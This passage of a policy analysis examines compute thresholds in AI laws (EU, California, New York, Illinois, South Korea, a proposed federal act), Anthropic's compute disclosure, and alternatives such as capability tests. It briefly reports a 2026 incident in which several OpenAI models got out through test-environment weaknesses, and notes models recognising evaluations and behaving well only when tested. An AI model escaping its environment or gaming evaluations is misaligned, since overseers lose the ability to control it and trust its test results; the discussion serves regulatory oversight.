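Anthropic's June framework supports him on incident reports. It would give developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, and it copies California's narrow definition of a reportable loss of control. It came out a month before the Hugging Face attack exposed the weakness in that definition. Amodei's later essay calls for reports of serious incidents but leaves the definition to whoever drafts the law.

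In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei's five rules as a minimum for effective legislation. He disagrees with Amodei's premise that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and calls even the best practices Anthropic promotes "woefully inadequate".

Casar's objection is more basic, because he wants to prohibit the most powerful systems. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in reply to the essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

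## Which models the thresholds catch and which they miss

Three American states and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 training operations, ten times the European Union's. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. The higher threshold therefore misses these models, including some that advanced the frontier when they came out.

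| Rule | Figure | What counts | Further condition | Main duty | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order | Over 10^26 | Operations used in training; stages not specified | None | Report plans, security and test results to Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | Over 10^25 | All training, plus generating private synthetic data | None, but the provider can dispute the systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force |
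| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Original training and later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework; report on models and incidents | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Enacted; applies from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
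| South Korea, Article 32 | At least 10^26 | Cumulative training; detailed rules still in draft | State-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad, serious harm | Assess and reduce risks; send the results to the ministry | In force, with a grace period on most fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Original training and later modifications | Revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Report on models and incidents; audits for large developers | Proposed |

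### One model under all seven rules

Suppose a developer sells the hypothetical model from the first section in all of these places. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer releases that version and only then decides to add reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

| Rule | 6 × 10^25, any revenue | 1.1 × 10^26, revenue above $500 million | 1.1 × 10^26, revenue below $500 million |
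|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full upper-tier duties | Same | Same |
| California | None | Framework, detailed model reports, incident reports | Basic model reports, incident reports |
| New York, from 2027 | None | As in California, plus registration | Basic model reports, incident reports |
| Illinois, from 2027 | None | As in New York, plus audits from 2028 | Basic model reports, incident reports |
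| South Korea | None under Article 32 | Article 32 duties if the system meets the other two conditions | Same |
| 2023 order, if still in force | None | Report to Commerce, if all training counts | Same |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | None | Model and incident reports; more if AI spending is at least $1 billion | Same, if revenue is above $50 million |

At 6 × 10^25 FLOP, only the EU imposes duties, whether the developer earns $20 million or $20 billion a year. The reinforcement learning could change whether duties apply under every other rule. The $500 million revenue threshold matters only in the three states.

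Under California's law, a company with $20 billion in revenue has no duties for a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue has duties for one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. If the large company also has a model above the threshold, it must publish a safety framework, but it still does not have to publish a transparency report on the smaller model or report incidents involving that model.

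Had the developer planned the reinforcement learning from the start, California's law would have covered it from the first day of pre-training.

### How many models are above each threshold

There is no official public count, so the available numbers are outside estimates, mainly from Epoch AI.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its estimates for individual models near that threshold are unreliable. Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of 3 even in its best-documented estimates, so a model listed at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have used anything from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25.

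Far fewer models were above 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, were at roughly 5 × 10^26. That year, Epoch also extrapolated past trends to project that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Earlier official expectations are hard to test against these model counts because they were about companies. The European Commission expected a handful of companies, and the US Commerce Department expected no more than 15 above its thresholds. One developer can release several models a year, so the 30 models above 10^25 may come from a fairly small group of companies. This evidence therefore does not prove Clark's prediction that the EU would cover far more companies than its drafters expected.

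Past growth suggests that leading models should by now be far above both thresholds. According to Ansari, frontier training compute doubles about every six months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's speculative estimate. Six doublings would bring the leading models to about 1.3 × 10^27 by March 2026, close to David Sacks's figure of 10^27.

### What Anthropic disclosed

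Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4, 2026, that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. He said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, some considerably less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure that day.

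According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Without that clarification, the statement would have been much less informative, because a model can use 6 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and nearly as many again in reinforcement learning.

Anthropic did not publish totals for individual models. It said only "most," so its largest models could be above 10^26, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 were. The statement also covers only released models, while the state laws apply to any larger models a developer uses internally too.

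Anthropic also did not explain how it counted. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model directly and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private training text. It could describe the model as below 10^26, but the total under the EU's method would be 1.1 × 10^26. The difference would not affect the model's status in the EU, where the threshold is lower, but it could determine whether the model is covered in a US state whose law does not mention synthetic data.

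Outsiders cannot check the statement, and it helps Anthropic's campaign for a threshold of 10^25. But McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models covered by the rules. He also acknowledged that publishing the information would put the company at some competitive disadvantage. These are reasons to take the disclosure seriously, though Anthropic could also benefit from a reputation for efficiency.

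Sacks and McCandlish could both be right. Sacks was describing the industry's leading models, while McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases, and other developers may use much more compute. But Anthropic's models are among the strongest available, so reaching the frontier cannot generally require 10^27 operations. An outside estimate of 10^27 for a model that used 9 × 10^25 would be too high by a factor of 11, which is within the error Epoch AI allows for its speculative entries.

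backslashN sees the disclosure as a problem for proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. If developers can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

### Whether compute kept the Hugging Face attack outside the law

McCandlish also argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face outside regulation, IT之家 reports. The threshold could have had that effect in California, because the state defines critical safety incidents in terms of frontier models. If every OpenAI model involved had been trained with less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack.

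Public information does not show that they had. KQED reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. McCandlish said Anthropic does not know other developers' figures.

The better-supported explanation is California's requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury. That requirement would have excluded the attack even if each model had used 10^27 operations, so lowering the compute threshold alone would not have made the attack reportable. Removing the injury requirement alone might not have either, if McCandlish is right about the compute. The legislature would have to change both to be sure of covering a similar attack.

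California's November report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", addresses the injury requirement by proposing that developers report any loss of control. Neither the Governor's release nor CalMatters' list of the report's recommendations mentions changing the 10^26 threshold. The release promises baseline standards for "all AI companies", but Wiblin describes them as binding on every large frontier company. If legislators keep the current definition of a frontier model, a company could still leave an incident unreported if it involved a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations.

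The EU's lower threshold makes it more likely that the models in such an attack are covered, but it does not guarantee a report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European reporting duty has important limits of its own and that regulators will have to interpret it in light of its purpose. The Act does let European regulators share what they learn with American regulators.

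### Better algorithms

The most damaging objection to a fixed threshold is that developers keep getting more from the same compute. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

Kaplan published figures that illustrate the problem. They compare each model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text before post-training, with its score on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. A lower loss is better. IT之家 gives these results for OpenAI's models:

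| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3. The first three models had almost the same loss, yet their scores differed by 22 points. Scores for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 while the loss hardly changed. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently gained a lot from what they did after pre-training.

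Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to limit pre-training loss, so the figures are only indirect evidence about compute. The EU and the American states count reinforcement learning, so their thresholds are more likely than a rule based on pre-training alone to catch a model like o3. But the laws count all operations equally, even though one in reinforcement learning may improve a model much more than one in pre-training.

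Suppose the compute needed to reach a certain level of ability halves every year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026 and about 6 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below even the European threshold. The real rate is uncertain and varies between abilities, but any steady improvement would eventually bring models with a given ability below a fixed threshold.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the law only needs to catch the first developers to reach a given ability, not everyone who reaches it. Those developers have usually used the most compute, and regulators can use what they learn from them to prepare for cheaper models later. This reply has been weaker since December, because Anthropic's disclosure means that some models below 10^26 were advancing the frontier. Regulators relying on a 10^26 threshold might therefore first encounter a dangerous ability in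 a model for which they had received no reports.

### Compute used after training

None of the thresholds counts customers' inference compute. Ansari argues that this is becoming a serious gap, and suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one system might take only 10^24 in another that uses much more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative rather than measured.

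Adding inference to the total would not help. The hypothetical model has 500 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10^12 operations to generate one token. If it generated 10 million tokens while working on a difficult problem, it would use 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold. Those tokens might let it solve a problem it could not solve with a short answer, but they would barely change the total. At the same rate per token, a popular chatbot would pass 10^26 operations after 100 trillion tokens, even if people used it only for simple tasks such as finding recipes.

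A better response is to use training compute to decide which models to test, and to test them with as much inference compute as a determined user could afford. The EU's requirement for up-to-date evaluations allows for this. California lets each developer decide in its safety framework.

Governments could also regulate inference directly. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting how people run models, and found that the technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. But their reliability varies widely. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and controls at cloud companies largely can't reach a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

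### Totals that only the developer can see

Governments have no independent technical means of checking the compute totals that developers report. A company just above a threshold could leave out some compute to appear below it, and a company that miscounted by accident might never find out. The problem is worse under US state laws, which do not require developers to report a total.

The objection applies to other measures too. Developers also run most capability tests on their own models and can choose which results to show. But compute use leaves records that someone else may hold, such as a cloud company's bills. Ansari considers these records usable now, although they miss companies with their own data centres and customers who split their work among several providers.

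Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. One set of classifiers did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested them against customers trying to hide their activity. Counters built into chips would be harder to avoid if they could resist tampering. Ansari reports an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use.

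Lawmakers could involve cloud companies much sooner. According to CSIS, the vetoed SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place them only on developers. Requiring cloud companies to keep usage records would make it riskier for a developer to leave out a large amount of compute, though it would not give regulators an exact total.

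### Similar ability with less counted training

A model's compute total may not include all the compute that went into it. A developer can build on existing models instead of training from scratch, and the laws differ on how much of the earlier compute counts. The EU, for instance, leaves out a teacher model's training compute.

Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is hard to game applies only while a developer keeps using the same method. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a company that switches to a method that needs less compute may fall below the threshold without trying to evade it. The laws therefore cannot solve the problem just by punishing evasion.

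The EU can designate a model below its 10^25 threshold. This is the most direct solution in force, but it depends on officials noticing the model. The three states and South Korea have no equivalent power.

### A lower threshold

Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 operations would be the simplest remedy. The 6 × 10^25 version of the hypothetical model would then count as a frontier model, as would any of the Claude models in McCandlish's statement that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

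It would also cover weaker models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a Claude model from 2026 could have used the same amount. No compute threshold could separate the two, even though their abilities would be very different. The size test in Anthropic's proposal would exempt smaller companies, but not large ones.

Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, cutting the threshold to a tenth offsets about three years and four months of progress.

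### Regular updates

The case for updating thresholds is that any fixed definition of the frontier goes out of date. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that if lawmakers define the frontier too broadly, relatively harmless models will face unnecessary regulation. But people who agree that a threshold should be updated can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it, as they do in Europe.

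Ansari notes that the study by Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. If the Commission had done so, and if Anthropic counts compute roughly as the EU does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Yet some of them were among the most advanced models in the world, the kind the Act's upper tier is meant to cover. The recommendation was reasonable when compute was a better guide to which models were most advanced, but it looks much riskier now.

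A review would be more useful if officials required every large developer to submit, in confidence, the training compute and main test results of its recent models. They could then check whether the threshold still separated stronger models from weaker ones, instead of relying on outside estimates and occasional disclosures. They would also need the power to act on what they found, which California's officials lack.

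### Capability tests

McCandlish and Kaplan both want regulators to look at what models can do. According to IT之家, Kaplan's suggestions include benchmarks run after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Like Amodei, he would add outside auditors based inside the companies and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successors.

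Tests like these could distinguish Llama 3.1 405B from a much stronger model trained with the same compute. They could also reveal problems unrelated to size. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behaviour, its small Haiku 5.5 model scored worse (3.19) than its large Fable 5.2 (2.67), which a compute threshold is more likely to cover. Fable could still be more dangerous, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves.

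Kaplan warned that the scores are hard to interpret because models are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well only during tests would look safer than it is. Developers can also train for a test. Kaplan objected to limits on pre-training loss because he thought companies could easily manipulate the loss, and the same objection applies to capability benchmarks.

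Capability tests can supplement a compute threshold more easily than replace it, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Emergency powers could work without a compute threshold, because officials would use them only once there was evidence of danger. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a proposal in California's November report would allow officials to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control.

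### Rules for companies instead of models

The remaining option is to regulate a developer based on its size or AI spending, and apply the duties to all of its advanced work. A company with $20 billion in revenue would then have to report a serious incident whether the model involved had used 6 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26. It would have less reason to argue about synthetic data, and an improvement in its algorithms would not take its newest model outside the law.

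This approach suits dangers that involve more than one model. Several OpenAI models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the weaknesses that let them out were in the company's test environment. The approach would also suit California's proposed quarterly reports, which would cover how a whole company divides its computing power. Ziosi lists which companies the rules should cover among the design choices that will shape the state's policy for years.

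Company size is a poor guide to which developers matter, as Bommasani and colleagues showed with the example of DeepSeek. Spending on AI research is a better test than revenue for a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, but it can still miss a small, efficient team.

Whether a law requires developers to meet both the compute test and the size test, or only one, would therefore matter as much as the numbers it sets. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both, which protects small companies but exempts a start-up with an exceptionally capable model. A law that covered developers meeting either test would include that start-up, along with many others whose models pose little danger. Lawmakers could limit the burden by requiring only a short notice and basic model evaluations from small developers. They could reserve audits and detailed safety frameworks for large companies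 and for models that do worryingly well on the evaluations.
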